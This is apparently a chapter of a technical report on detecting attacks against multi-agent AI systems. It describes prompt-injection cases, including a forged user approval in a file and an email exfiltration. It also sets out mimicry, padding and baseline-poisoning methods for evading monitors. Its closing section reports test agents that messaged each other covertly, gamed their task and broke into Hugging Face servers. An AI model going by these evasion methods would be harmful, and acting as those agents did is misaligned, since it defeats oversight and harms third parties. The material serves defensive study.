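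#### How two stages combine

Suppose the first layer has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Of 1.8 million prompts, 18 of them attacks, it passes about 16 attacks and 18,000 harmless prompts to the language model. The model then processes about 1% of the traffic instead of all of it, which is the main saving. If it detects 90% of the attacks it receives, it catches about 15 of the original 18, and overall recall is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

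To keep the total under 30 alerts, the language model can wrongly confirm only about 15 of the 18,000 harmless cases, a false positive rate of 0.09%. That rate is much easier to achieve than 8 in a million, but the cases are harder to judge because the first layer selected them for looking suspicious. The language model's false positive rate on ordinary sessions would therefore underestimate its rate on these cases.

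The second layer can't catch an attack that the first one misses. In Microsoft's example, the email agent consults the research agent once and sends one email. A first layer that looks for high volume and repetition would probably not flag this, so the language model, which might well have detected the injected text, would never read it.

The reviewer also needs the content of prompts and responses, so Google's service works only if developers record it in the opt-in fields that OpenTelemetry leaves empty by default. Salesforce, by contrast, uses a second model only to explain alerts. That model receives the measurements behind an alert and puts them into plain English. The team kept the detector simple so that the explanation would match the detector's calculations, and accepted that a more complex detector might be more accurate.

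#### Agreement with human analysts

A separate Salesforce system shows why a reviewer's accuracy can be misleading. Levi's *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage* describes a language-model agent that sorts the several hundred general security alerts the company receives each day. The system retrieves logs and guidance, has several agents judge the same case from different perspectives, and leaves low-confidence cases to people. It agreed with human analysts on roughly 95% of past cases.

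The base rate matters here too. If analysts had dismissed 95% of those past alerts as harmless, an agent that dismissed every alert would also have agreed with them 95% of the time, while missing every attack. Levi gives no separate agreement figure for alerts that turned out to be real. That figure would be more useful than overall agreement, because a reviewer's worst mistake is to close a real alert.

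### An overseeing agent for the whole system

Google's published example concerns one agent, whereas *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies language-model review to the interactions among several. (This is a different team from the one behind A-Trust.) The overseeing agent, also called SentinelAgent, turns telemetry into an execution graph, with agents and tools as nodes and each message or tool call as an edge.

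It checks the graph at three levels:

1. **Nodes.** A safety model looks for attempts to override an agent's rules and for tool calls that don't match what the agent was supposed to do.
2. **Edges.** A second tool looks for injected instructions in what passes between nodes.
3. **Paths.** SentinelAgent compares the sequence of steps with a library of attack paths, because steps that look harmless one by one can do damage together.

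SentinelAgent compares each path with a library of suspicious paths, which a language model drafts from the agents' roles, tools and permissions and security experts revise. The initial idea was to treat every unexpected path as a possible attack, but this would have caused too many false positives. When a path matches the library, SentinelAgent checks its nodes and edges again with a stricter setting. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person.

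#### The two case studies

He et al. first tested SentinelAgent on an email assistant with three agents, one each to classify, summarize and reply to incoming mail. In one staged attack, a message that claims to come from a personnel department asks the recipient to reply and to forward it to another address. The replying agent forwards it, including a link to a malicious website. In another attack, a stranger asks what the user is doing. The agent checks the calendar and answers that the user is busy with his wife's dinner.

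Both attacks follow paths that the assistant also uses for ordinary mail. He et al. acknowledge this and say that SentinelAgent detects the attacks from the state of the nodes and edges. But they also list the step from the classifier to the replying agent as a path deviation, and automatic replies normally include that step. The step is wrong only if this particular email should have gone elsewhere, which can't be determined from the path alone.

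The second system was Magentic-One, a general-purpose group of agents from Microsoft. The attack made one of its agents run code that uploaded a local file to an outside server. SentinelAgent traced the chain from the first ambiguous instruction to the code's execution.

The case studies show that the graph can represent two quite different systems and that SentinelAgent can explain an attack across several agents. They don't measure how well it detects attacks in general. He and colleagues generated the traces themselves, and they analyzed each system's attack paths before testing it. They don't report recall, or the false positive rate on a large body of harmless work. A library of known attack paths resembles a set of signatures, so its coverage depends on which paths someone has thought of in advance. He and colleagues say the quality of these policies limits accuracy the most.

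### A reviewer that reads the attacker's text

A reviewing model has to read a web page to judge whether it contained an injection. The attacker can therefore include text aimed at the reviewer as well as the agent, such as a claim that the security team has approved the transfer. In their threat model, He and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised SentinelAgent, but they acknowledge that it is susceptible to hostile inputs, like any other language model.

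Their Magentic-One trace shows how this could happen. The user asked the agents to open a text file. The file contained a forged continuation of the agents' conversation, in which one agent asked whether it was safe to run a script and the user said yes. The coordinator then gave the order to run the script, although the real user had not approved it. A reviewer that receives the run as one long transcript could make the same mistake and conclude that the user had given permission.

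The software can make this harder by using the trace, not the text, to tell the reviewer where each passage came from. Here, the reviewer would learn that the "yes" came from a file. A forged approval may still influence the reviewer, but the contradiction is at least visible.

A company can also limit what a misled AI reviewer can do. Under SentinelAgent's rule for suspicious paths, if a path looks dangerous but the language-based checks find nothing, a person decides. An analyst therefore still reviews the case even if an attacker persuades the models that each step is harmless, whereas the same persuasion would end the investigation if the reviewer could close cases by itself.

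Salesforce's explaining model is much less exposed to prompt injection because it receives measurements instead of prompts. An attacker can influence the number of database calls but can't easily use that number to manipulate the model. For the same reason, the model can't find the injected sentence that an analyst would want to see.

### Ways to respond

Once an alert seems credible, a company can intervene at several points. The table compares the main options.

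| Response | What it stops | What it leaves in place | Harm if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the agent off | Its messages and actions | Agents it has already influenced | The group loses a working agent |
| Block or rewrite a message | One step in the spread | The source of the message | Delay, or loss of useful content |
| Correct the agent's activations | Abnormal reasoning | The hostile text in its input | A healthy agent reasons differently |
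| Block a tool | One kind of damage | Other tools | Tasks that need the tool fail |
| Revoke credentials | Access, including with stolen copies | Data already taken | Everything that shares the credentials stops |
| Call a person | Nothing until the person acts | The attack, in the meantime | An analyst's time |

#### Cutting off an agent or replacing its message

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard cut off the agents they flag. Shi and colleagues object that cutting off an agent usually comes too late to protect data it has already sent, and that it disrupts the group's work, especially if the agent is central to it. SAIGuard instead blocks the hostile message or requests a new one from a healthy sender.

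Shi and colleagues also measured how often the group still answered correctly. The middle column gives the highest accuracy among the detectors that isolate agents.

| Attack | No defense | Best isolating detector | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 84.6% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| Tool attack | 40.2% | 68.2% | 88.2% |
| Memory poisoning | 52.7% | 78.4% | 94.3% |
| Altered messages | 77.7% | 88.1% | 89.0% |

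SAIGuard's large lead in the second and third rows may partly reflect the isolating detectors' failure to stop many of those attacks, since successful attacks lower accuracy too. The last row is a better test of whether isolation itself lowers accuracy, because the senders of altered messages were healthy and cutting them off could only do harm. Yet the best isolating detector came within one percentage point of SAIGuard. As in BlindGuard's tests, all the agents answered the same question, so the remaining agents could make up for the loss of the isolated ones.

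Replacing the message helps only if the sender is healthy and the attacker can't alter the replacement too. If a poisoned page is still in the sender's input, the sender may produce the same summary again.

#### Correcting activations

AcMAS, the detector that compares an agent's activations with a normal prototype, can also change them. Xu and colleagues move the activation h of a flagged agent toward the prototype μ:

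h(corrected) = h + λ · (μ − h)

The factor λ sets the strength of the correction. The prototype in the earlier example was (0.7, 0.7). An agent with the activation (1, 0) has a distance of 0.29 from it, which exceeds the threshold of 0.12. If λ is 0.5, the corrected activation is (0.85, 0.35), and the distance falls to 0.08. The agent then continues working from the corrected state.

Xu and colleagues report that systems with this correction completed 97% of tasks, compared with 83% for systems that isolated agents, and that attacks succeeded 3% of the time. The response may not explain the entire difference of 14 percentage points, because the isolating systems also had less accurate detectors. They probably removed healthy agents more often and left some compromised ones in place.

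If AcMAS flags a healthy agent because its task is new, the correction pushes the agent's reasoning back toward the old task. Nobody may notice this mistake, whereas people would notice that an isolated agent was missing. When an agent really has been attacked, the hostile text stays in its input, so the correction may have to be repeated at each step.

#### Credentials, tools and people

Revoking an agent's credentials works even if an attacker has copied them and is using them from another computer. Cutting off the agent would not stop that attacker. Revocation is most precise when each agent has its own credentials. If ten agents share one access token, revoking it because of a false alarm about one agent stops all ten.

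Google's service allows a narrower intervention. An application can request the findings and compare their severity and probability with thresholds its developers chose. If a finding exceeds them, the application blocks further tool calls or stops a later turn of the conversation. In the inventory example, the agent could lose access to list_inventory for one user and keep working for everyone else.

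Salesforce plans to let its system end a session, revoke a token or lock an agent without asking an analyst, but only when behavior crosses a "statistically impossible" threshold. How rarely healthy agents cross such a threshold depends on how their measurements are distributed. A normally distributed measurement deviates from its mean by more than 4.5 standard deviations about seven times in a million. Without assuming a normal distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees a rate below 8 in a million only at about 360 standard deviations. Agents' workloads can vary enormously between easy and hard tasks, so a threshold based on the normal distribution could lock far more healthy agents than intended.

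A person can find out things that no log contains, for instance by asking the user whether the payroll really was meant for a new accountant. But people are slow, and false alarms make them less attentive. Axelsson cites old advice that a thief should break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

### Acting at once or waiting

Whether to act on an alert depends on what a mistake costs in each direction. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, D the damage that acting now would prevent, and C the cost of interrupting a healthy agent. Acting is worthwhile on average if p · D exceeds (1 − p) · C, which means

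p > C ÷ (C + D)

Suppose a leak costs $50,000 and pausing an email agent until someone has checked it costs $50. The pause pays off if at least 0.1% of alerts are real. With 1.8 million prompts and a false positive rate of 1%, precision is 0.09%, so pausing on every alert loses money, costing $900,000 a day to prevent $810,000 in damage. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the cost falls to $90,000 and the pause is clearly worthwhile, although more than 99% of the alerts are still false. Shutting down a coordinator at a cost of $20,000 requires a precision of at least 29%, which only the last row of the earlier table reaches.

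A company can therefore accept many more false alarms when the response is reversible and causes little disruption than when it is highly disruptive. This assumes that the alert arrives in time, because D includes only damage that hasn't happened yet. Salesforce's system runs in daily batches and detects abuse 12 to 24 hours after it occurs. If an attacker steals the same amount of data every day for a month, an alert one day late can still prevent nearly all of the loss, but if a hijacked agent sends everything in one email, D is zero by the time of the alert. Salesforce plans to score sessions while they run.

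Google's analysis runs alongside the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but the request continues while it is being analyzed. The analysis can stop the inventory agent partway through the catalog, but it would probably finish too late to stop a single email. Stopping the email requires a check before the action, as in SAIGuard or Agent-Sentry, and every harmless action then has to wait for the check too.

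Waiting also has an advantage, because further signals can confirm or weaken the first. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the problem as a choice of how long to wait before acting on an intrusion signal. In simulations, a simple policy that looks only a short way ahead behaved much like the optimal one and did better than common rules such as acting after a fixed number of signals.

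A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate is 90 times as likely to raise an alert for an attack as for a harmless case, so each independent alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 90. If the initial probability of an attack is one in 100,000, it rises to 0.09% after one alert, 7.5% after two and 88% after three. However, repeated alerts about one agent are rarely independent. An agent with a harmless new task may trigger the same false alarm on every call, in which case a third alert adds almost no evidence to the first. An alert from a second detector that reads different data, such as the mail server's log, gives better confirmation.

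How long a company can safely wait also depends on what the agent is allowed to do in the meantime. While analysts look for a second signal, the company could let the agent keep reading and drafting but hold its outgoing emails and payments, so that a false alert would only delay them.

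## Attackers who imitate normal agent behaviour

Holding an agent's emails until a second alert arrives works only if there was a first alert. An attacker who knows roughly how a detector works can try to avoid triggering one. A detector measures only certain features of an agent's behavior, such as the order of its tool calls or how closely its messages resemble those of other agents. An attack evades the detector if some version of it still does harm while keeping every measured feature in the normal range. Security researchers call this a mimicry attack, and they call any attack designed with knowledge of the defense an adaptive attack.

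An attacker can succeed unnoticed only if the detector accepts as normal at least one course of action that reaches the attacker's goal. Suppose the goal is to steal one payroll file. A detector that raises an alert above 24 emails a day accepts an attack that sends the file in a single email. If the detector also flags unfamiliar recipients, this attack works only if the attacker can read a mailbox to which the agent already writes. Each feature added to the detector narrows the range of actions it accepts as normal, but also increases the chance that it flags harmless work.

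### From system calls to provenance graphs

In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto applied this reasoning to detectors that, like the one built by Forrest and colleagues, look for unfamiliar short sequences of system calls. Their paper, *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, explains that an intruder can insert harmless calls between the damaging ones until every short sequence also occurs in normal operation. They modified a known attack on a file server in this way to evade pH, a detector based on Forrest and colleagues' method.

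The same idea applies to an agent's tool calls. Suppose a detector checks only pairs of consecutive calls. In normal sessions, the agent often writes a summary after reading a file and often sends an email after writing a summary, but it never sends an email directly after reading a file. The detector would flag an attacker who makes the agent read a file and email it immediately, but would miss one who makes it write a summary in between, because both of those pairs occur in normal sessions. Checking three calls at a time would catch the second attack only if that sequence never occurs in normal work.

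*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla et al., 2006) showed a similar weakness in network detectors that learn how often each byte value occurs in normal packets. An attacker can encode the attack differently and add padding until the byte frequencies look normal. The padding doesn't affect what the attack does at its target.

Packet size limits this kind of disguise. If an attack contains 40 bytes of a value that normally makes up 5% of a packet, padding alone can bring it back to 5% only if the packet is at least 800 bytes long. If normal packets never exceed 600 bytes, a detector that also checks length would catch the attack. The attacker would then have to find another encoding or split the attack up.

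In 2023, Goyal and colleagues extended mimicry to provenance graphs, which represent processes, files and network connections as points, and actions such as reading or writing as lines between them. Detectors often judge a process by its mix of actions and neighbors. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attack adds harmless structures to the graph until the surroundings of a malicious process resemble those of a normal one. The detectors StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector were highly vulnerable to this attack.

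If five of a process's ten recorded actions are suspicious, an attacker can reduce their share from 50% to 5% by adding 90 ordinary actions. A detector that looks at proportions then gives the five actions much less weight, even though they are still in the record. The padding doesn't affect a detector that looks for one forbidden action.

### How later detectors performed

Several teams have since tested new detectors against attacks that imitate normal agent behaviour. Their results are encouraging, but most of the attacks were not designed to evade the detector being tested.

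#### ProvAgent

ProvAgent is a host-based detector that learns how each named program, file and network port normally behaves. For each name, it calculates the center of the normal examples and a radius that encloses 98% of them. It raises an alert if something falls outside the radius for its own name, or behaves more like something with a different name. For example, if a process named nginx, a web server, starts behaving like a program that searches for files, ProvAgent raises an alert even though searching for files is normal on that computer.

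This makes padding harder, because the added activity has to be normal for the particular program. Yan and colleagues ran Goyal and colleagues' published attack code on a standard set of recorded attacks and report that ProvAgent's performance remained stable. They argue that adding harmless activity that is unusual for the program makes a process more suspicious. An attacker who knew this rule would add activity typical of nginx. The test does not show how ProvAgent would respond to such an attack.

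ProvAgent's performance was stable in the mimicry test, but its first stage missed most of the attack entities even before any imitation. On the same data, it found 19, missed 53 and raised 1,941 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts were correct. These figures add up to 72 attack entities, while those of the other detectors add up to 68.

Relying on features that an attacker can set at will is also dangerous, as ProvAgent's design illustrates. Yan and colleagues found that giving the model more detail about names did not improve detection. They attribute this to the model inferring what a process was from its name and paying less attention to how the process behaved. An attacker can easily give a malicious program a trusted name, and one who controls an agent can also falsify the agent's description of its task.

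#### SHIELD

*From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests SHIELD, a detector that uses a language model to read host logs. A smaller model first selects the most unusual half-hour periods. SHIELD then collects suspicious events and up to 500 related ones, adds a profile of normal activity, and prompts the language model to reconstruct the attack and name the malicious processes, files and addresses.

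Sun and colleagues also used Goyal and colleagues' code, on recordings from the same exercise that Yan and colleagues used in their test. They added between 1,000 and 4,000 false events. Adding 1,000 changed nothing. The table shows the result of adding 4,000, with precision and recall calculated from the counts.

| | Before imitation | With 4,000 added events |
|---|---|---|
| True detections | 15 | 14 |
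| False detections | 0 | 3 |
| Attack entities missed | 32 | 33 |
| Recall | 32% | 30% |
| Precision | 100% | 82% |

The added events reduced SHIELD's true detections by only one, but SHIELD had already missed 32 of the 47 attack entities. The entities it found may have been the most conspicuous, which are also the hardest to disguise.

The attack code was also poorly suited to SHIELD, because it distorts the numerical summary of a graph, whereas SHIELD's models process the events as text. An attacker who adapted to SHIELD would try to influence what the first model selects or how the language model interprets it. Sun and colleagues describe a disguise that affected interpretation in their preliminary work. The attacker in the recorded exercise had given a known attack tool a meaningless file name, and language models that received the logs without SHIELD's other steps failed to detect the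 tool.

SHIELD's first step could also be vulnerable to padding. It scores each half-hour by averaging the anomaly scores of the most unusual 10% of its events. Suppose a half-hour contains ten attack events that score 1.0 and 90 harmless events that score 0.1. The top 10% is then the ten attack events, so the half-hour scores 1.0. If the attacker adds 300 more harmless events that score 0.1, the top 10% grows to 40 events and the score falls to about 0.33. In the mimicry test, 4,000 events did not lower the score this way on this recording, but the test doesn't cover an attacker who concentrates them in the same half-hour as the attack.

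#### IDSMorph

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *IDSMorph*, describe a network detector that compares traffic in several ways at once. Visits to the same online service tend to produce similar patterns of packets, even when the content differs. IDSMorph therefore builds separate baselines for each service and makes four comparisons:

- a connection with other connections to the same service
- a connection with those to similar services on other servers
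- a client's visits to one service with other clients' visits to it
- a client's activity across all services with that of other clients

IDSMorph raises an alert if any of the four differs too much from normal. An attacker who copies the packet sizes of an ordinary visit may still contact services in an unusual order.

Fu and colleagues tested attacks that hid behind encrypted proxies, slowly sent packets of random sizes, or copied the packet lengths and bytes of normal traffic. The F1 score of the detector IDSMorph fell by less than 2 points out of 100, while the other detectors' scores fell by more than 66. When the attack also copied how legitimate users interacted with a service, IDSMorph's score fell by less than 3 points. Fu and colleagues say that the imitated interactions still differed from real ones, and that an attacker who also matched a client's behavior across services might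 remove the remaining evidence.

Fu and colleagues then ran IDSMorph for a month in a research organization, where a red team (testers who play the attacker) chose its own methods and timing. IDSMorph reached a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.9999. Known attack traffic made up less than 0.0005% of 2.268 billion records, or at most about 11,300. At the reported precision, IDSMorph would have raised only about one false alert in the month. That is remarkably few for a detector that raises an alert when any one of four comparisons fails, and the result needs independent confirmation. The researchers point out that records of the staged attacks don't prove that all other traffic was harmless.

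Like other network detectors, IDSMorph would probably miss the theft in Microsoft's example of the poisoned web page, because it reads neither the recipient nor the attachments.

### What changes when the target is an agent

The attacks on system calls and network packets required technical work to make malicious activity look normal. Hijacking an agent avoids much of this work, because the same model still writes the agent's emails in the same style and the same software still sends them. An attacker who needs a false message to sound like a colleague's report can use a language model to produce many versions with almost no effort.

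An agent's normal behaviour also varies more than that of a program with fixed code. A baseline broad enough to accept both the easy and the hard tasks of a research agent leaves an attacker plenty of room to act without being flagged.

An attacker who imitates normal behaviour still has to do something harmful. Yan and colleagues similarly assume that an intruder on a computer can imitate normal behaviour but must interact with the system's resources to achieve anything, and that those interactions leave traces. To steal a file through an agent, the attacker has to get the contents to a place where they can read them, whatever wording they use.

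The table gives a rough assessment of how easily an attacker can keep different features normal.

| Feature | Can a theft keep it normal? | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Style of messages | Usually, because the agent's own model writes them | Very little |
| Order of tool calls | Often, if the theft takes place within an ordinary task | A longer run that leaves more records |
| Amount of data | Yes, by taking a little at a time | Time |
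| Recipient | Only if the attacker can use a familiar address | Access to a second account |
| Origin of the recipient's address | Rarely, if software outside the agent records it | Control of a trusted source |

An attacker who imitates an agent's normal behaviour may have to steal data very slowly. Suppose an agent normally reads 50 customer records a day, and an attacker can add ten without causing an alert. Stealing 10,000 records would take 1,000 days, during which the company might replace the agent or find the attack by chance. Imitation does not slow down an attacker who needs only one password or one contract.

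Some attacks have no distinctive effect outside the text that agents read and write. For example, an attacker may hide an instruction in a purchasing agent's input to make it recommend a particular supplier. Recommending suppliers is part of the agent's ordinary work, so a record of recipients or files would not reveal the instruction's influence. To detect the attack, someone would have to find the instruction in the input or check the recommendation against other evidence.

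### How imitation narrows the margin

BlindGuard's score, which is an agent's average similarity to all agents (itself included) with the sign reversed, makes the effect of imitation easy to calculate. In a group of four, suppose that three honest agents have identical representations and that the compromised agent's similarity to each of them is s. The scores are

honest agent: −(3 + s) ÷ 4

compromised agent: −(1 + 3s) ÷ 4

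and the gap between them is (1 − s) ÷ 2.

| Similarity of the compromised agent to the others | Honest agent's score | Compromised agent's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | −0.85 | −0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | −0.95 | −0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | −0.99 | −0.96 | 0.03 |

The compromised agent still has the highest score in every row, so a detector that always flags the most unusual agent would find it. But real honest agents are never identical. If their similarity to each other is h, the gap between the compromised agent's score and theirs becomes (h − s) ÷ 2. Once the compromised agent resembles the honest agents as much as they resemble each other, the gap is zero and the scores no longer distinguish it.

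Imitation is therefore easier when agents have different tasks, as they do in most working systems. In such systems, h is lower, and a compromised agent can send messages quite different from the others' without standing out.

### BlindGuard against one adaptive attack

Miao and colleagues tested whether this kind of disguise would defeat BlindGuard. In the original test, compromised agents argued for a wrong answer to a common-sense question. In the adaptive version, they also received the correct answer and imitated the reasoning behind it while still defending the wrong one. This was meant to make their text more like that of the honest agents.

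The table compares the results with those for the ordinary attack. Success rates are for the third round of discussion.

| Network | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Success rate, ordinary attack | Success rate, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 80.0% | 76.9% | 23.7% | 21.4% |
| Tree | 74.7% | 76.0% | 24.0% | 27.7% |
| Star | 85.8% | 83.6% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Random | 75.1% | 77.8% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

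Detection was slightly worse under the adaptive attack in two networks and slightly better in the other two. The average AUC was 78.9% with the ordinary attack and 78.6% with the adaptive one. BlindGuard found roughly three in four compromised agents under both attacks.

One explanation is that BlindGuard can detect a wrong argument even when it closely resembles a correct one. Another is that the disguise didn't work. Miao and colleagues don't report how similar the disguised text was to the honest agents' text, so the test doesn't show whether s rose.

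The attack success rates are also hard to interpret, because there is no result for the adaptive attack without a defense. Even though G-Safeguard detected nearly all the attackers in the ordinary test, the attack success rate was still about 19%. Much of that is probably ordinary error, and the adaptive attack's rates of 21 to 28% are not much higher. BlindGuard may have contained the adaptive attack, or agents that imitated correct reasoning may have been less persuasive.

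Miao and colleagues tried only one simple, handwritten disguise, whereas a determined attacker would try many and keep those that worked. In NIST's tests of agent hijacking, the strongest attack developed against the model succeeded more than seven times as often as the strongest existing attack. If each of ten disguises had an independent 25% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one would escape is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. An attacker benefits from these odds only if they can test the disguises in private or try repeatedly without losing access.

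BlindGuard did worse on Xu and colleagues' stealthy injections than in the adaptive test. Its F1 on the injections was 0.58, compared with 0.95 for their activation-based detector, AcMAS. In the adaptive test, BlindGuard's F1 and recall were both about 0.73. The two tests used different models and different proportions of compromised agents, but the lower score suggests that some attacks are harder for BlindGuard to detect than the hand-written disguise. Miao and colleagues also acknowledge that BlindGuard may fail against attacks crafted to stay close to normal text.

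AcMAS's higher score also doesn't show that it can detect attackers who imitate normal behaviour. The stealthy attacks looked harmless to a reader, but nobody had designed them to keep the model's activations close to normal. An adaptive test of AcMAS would need attacks designed to do that.

### Gradual poisoning of the baseline

An attacker can also change what the detector treats as normal. Many baselines update themselves to stay current. If an attacker repeatedly does something slightly unusual that the detector doesn't flag, the baseline moves toward that behaviour, and the attacker can then go a little further.

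Suppose a detector flags any session in which an agent reads more than 1.5 times its usual number of files. The baseline starts at 20 files, and each accepted session moves it one-tenth of the way toward that session's file count. An attacker who controls every session and reads as many files as the limit allows raises the baseline by 5% each time. After 48 sessions, the baseline has risen more than tenfold, to about 208 files, and the detector accepts sessions that read up to about 312.

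The attack is much weaker if most sessions are honest. If the attacker controls only one session in ten and the agent reads 20 files in each of the others, the honest sessions pull the baseline back almost completely, so it never rises above about 22 and the attacker can never read more than 31 files. The danger depends on how much of the data the attacker can influence over a long period. A poisoned memory entry that affects every task is more dangerous in this respect than a web page the agent visits once.

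IDSMorph shows how hard it is to distinguish poisoning from legitimate change. It compares the newest center of normal traffic with up to eight earlier ones. If a statistical test finds that the series is not stable, IDSMorph assumes that normal traffic has changed and adopts the new center. Otherwise, it uses the earlier centers to smooth out brief disturbances. This smoothing protects the baseline against a short burst of attack traffic, but a sustained shift by an attacker could look like a lasting change in how people use the service.

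For protection against attackers, IDSMorph relies mainly on the assumption that harmless behaviour dominates. Fu and colleagues assume that attackers control fewer than half of the devices. Even this may not be enough, because IDSMorph treats the largest cluster as normal, and that cluster need not contain most of the traffic. If harmless connections form clusters of 30%, 25% and 10%, an attack cluster with the remaining 35% would be the largest and would be treated as normal. Comparing the service with similar ones elsewhere can expose the problem, unless the attacker dominates those too. Fu and colleagues list sustained poisoning and coordinated imitation across services as unsolved.

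AcMAS has a similar exposure when it updates its prototype after each round.

#### A fixed reference

The usual remedy is to keep a second baseline that does not update. For the file-reading agent, the company could store the original value of 20 and raise an alert if the moving baseline exceeds it by 50%. An attacker who raises the baseline by 5% per session would trigger the alert in the ninth session, when the agent reads about 44 files, long before the limit reaches 300.

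The fixed reference must come from a period without attacks. ProvAgent learns what is normal from such a period, and Yan and colleagues concede that this is a problem if a company has few old records or suspects that an intruder is already present. They suggest generating normal records in a controlled environment instead. For an agent, this could mean running a set of known tasks in an isolated copy of the system, with no access to outside text. The resulting reference would be free of attacks but would cover only the tasks chosen for those runs.

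A fixed reference also becomes outdated. If the company gives the agent a larger job, the moving baseline may legitimately move beyond the allowed distance from the reference. Someone then has to review the change and approve a new reference. This is more work than letting the baseline update itself, but only large shifts need review. The reviewer should use evidence from outside the detector, such as a record that the agent's duties changed on the date of the shift. If the reviewer routinely approves every shift, the fixed reference offers no more protection than the moving baseline.

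### Making imitation harder

A detector cannot rule out imitation if some harmful action matches normal work in every feature the detector measures. Defenders can make such actions rarer, harder to carry out or less harmful.

#### Independent signals

Two detectors should use different kinds of data, because an imitation attack that looks normal in one kind may not look normal in another. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of escaping each detector. If the detectors' errors are independent, it has a 9% chance of escaping both. If both detectors use embeddings of the same messages, an attack that escapes one will probably escape the other, so the chance of escaping both stays close to 30%.

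The company also has to decide how to combine the alerts. The table continues the example for detectors that each have a 1% false positive rate and whose false alarms are independent.

| Rule | Imitation attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alert if either detector objects | 91% | 1.99% |
| Alert only if both object | 49% | 0.01% |

When attacks are rare, raising an alarm only if both detectors flag the behaviour is attractive because it nearly eliminates false alarms. But it also helps the imitator, who then has to evade only one detector. IDSMorph instead raises an alarm if any of its four comparisons flags the behaviour. A company could use both rules for different purposes. If either detector flagged an outgoing email, the company could delay it for a minute while a slower check runs, and shut the agent down only if both did.

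#### Effects and data flow

Checks on an action's effects target what the attacker needs to achieve. For example, a rule that payroll files may go only to three named accountants applies however naturally the agent words its email. Dang recommends exact lists of permitted values, which work for payments and payroll but not for an agent whose job is to write to new customers.

Tracking where data comes from, as Agent-Sentry does, can cover some of the remaining cases. But software that only looks for copied text can't trace what an agent has paraphrased. A stricter system could treat everything an agent writes after reading an untrusted page as untrusted. Paraphrasing wouldn't help the attacker then, but a research agent reads untrusted pages constantly, so the system would treat nearly all the agent's work as untrusted.

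An attacker can also try to make the effect itself look normal, for instance by taking over a real accountant's mailbox so that the agent sends the payroll to an approved address. The company's best chance of detecting this is in the accountant's login records, which the agent's telemetry does not include.

#### Secret and varied detectors

An attacker who doesn't know which features a detector measures can't easily decide what to imitate. Keeping those details secret takes little effort, but it is a weak defense on its own because employees change jobs, vendors publish documentation, and an attacker may buy the same product. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in the detector. Hiding the detector does not hide normal behavior, either. Fu and colleagues assume the attacker already knows which services people use and how they typically use them.

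Secrecy is more valuable if every failed attempt has consequences. The calculation with ten disguises assumed that the attacker could keep trying. If the company revokes access after the first detected attempt, an attacker who can't test in private gets one try with a 25% chance of success instead of ten tries with a combined chance of 94%.

A company can also vary which features it checks. Suppose it checks a random three of ten features each day. An attack that is abnormal in only one of them has a 30% chance of being detected on each day and a 97% chance over ten days. Checking all ten features would catch it on the first day, and random selection does little against a theft completed within a day. Random selection makes sense when the checks are expensive, such as reviews by a large language model, or when running all of them would cause too many false alarms.

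#### Limited permissions

Limiting an agent's permissions works even if an attacker imitates normal behaviour perfectly. If the agent that reads web pages can't open payroll files, an instruction hidden in a web page can't make it read them. In a multi-agent system, the company also has to limit what that agent can ask other agents to do. In Microsoft's example, the research agent never needed access to the documents, because the email agent had it.

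Giving an agent fewer permissions also makes detection easier. Reducing its tools from five to three cuts the number of possible three-call sequences from 125 to 27. The baseline can then be narrower, and an attacker has fewer normal sequences in which to hide a harmful step.

Such restrictions make an agent less useful. An email agent that can write only to known contacts can't answer a new customer. The company could let it draft such messages and require a person to approve the first email to each new address. This protects against an attacker who inserts an unfamiliar address, if the person checks the recipient and the attachments before approving. After 50 harmless requests in a row, many people would approve the next one without looking, so the company should ask for approval only where a mistake would do serious harm.

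## What monitoring caught and missed in recent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents made little effort to look normal to the testers. They wrote their plans in plain language and OpenAI stored the text, but the company's monitoring of such reasoning had focused on other kinds of work.

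The two most detailed accounts of the agents' behavior are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published in August 2026. Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. Their work did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response, so most of what is known about OpenAI's alerts comes from OpenAI.

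### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but all of them could fetch software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. On July 8, agents began leaving messages for each other there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

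The agents were trying to pass the test, but many had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended. They soon found other ways to produce the expected answers. However, they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

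This was overreach, since no outsider had hijacked the agents. But the records of agents that joined late would look much like those of a hijack. Other agents sent them assignments, which METR notes they may have taken as instructions. An analyst who searched their inputs would find that they had begun to obey text written by another agent in the same test.

### Warnings before the breach

The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11. OpenAI's staff or tools had already detected related activity three times.

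| Date | What they noticed | What OpenAI did | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
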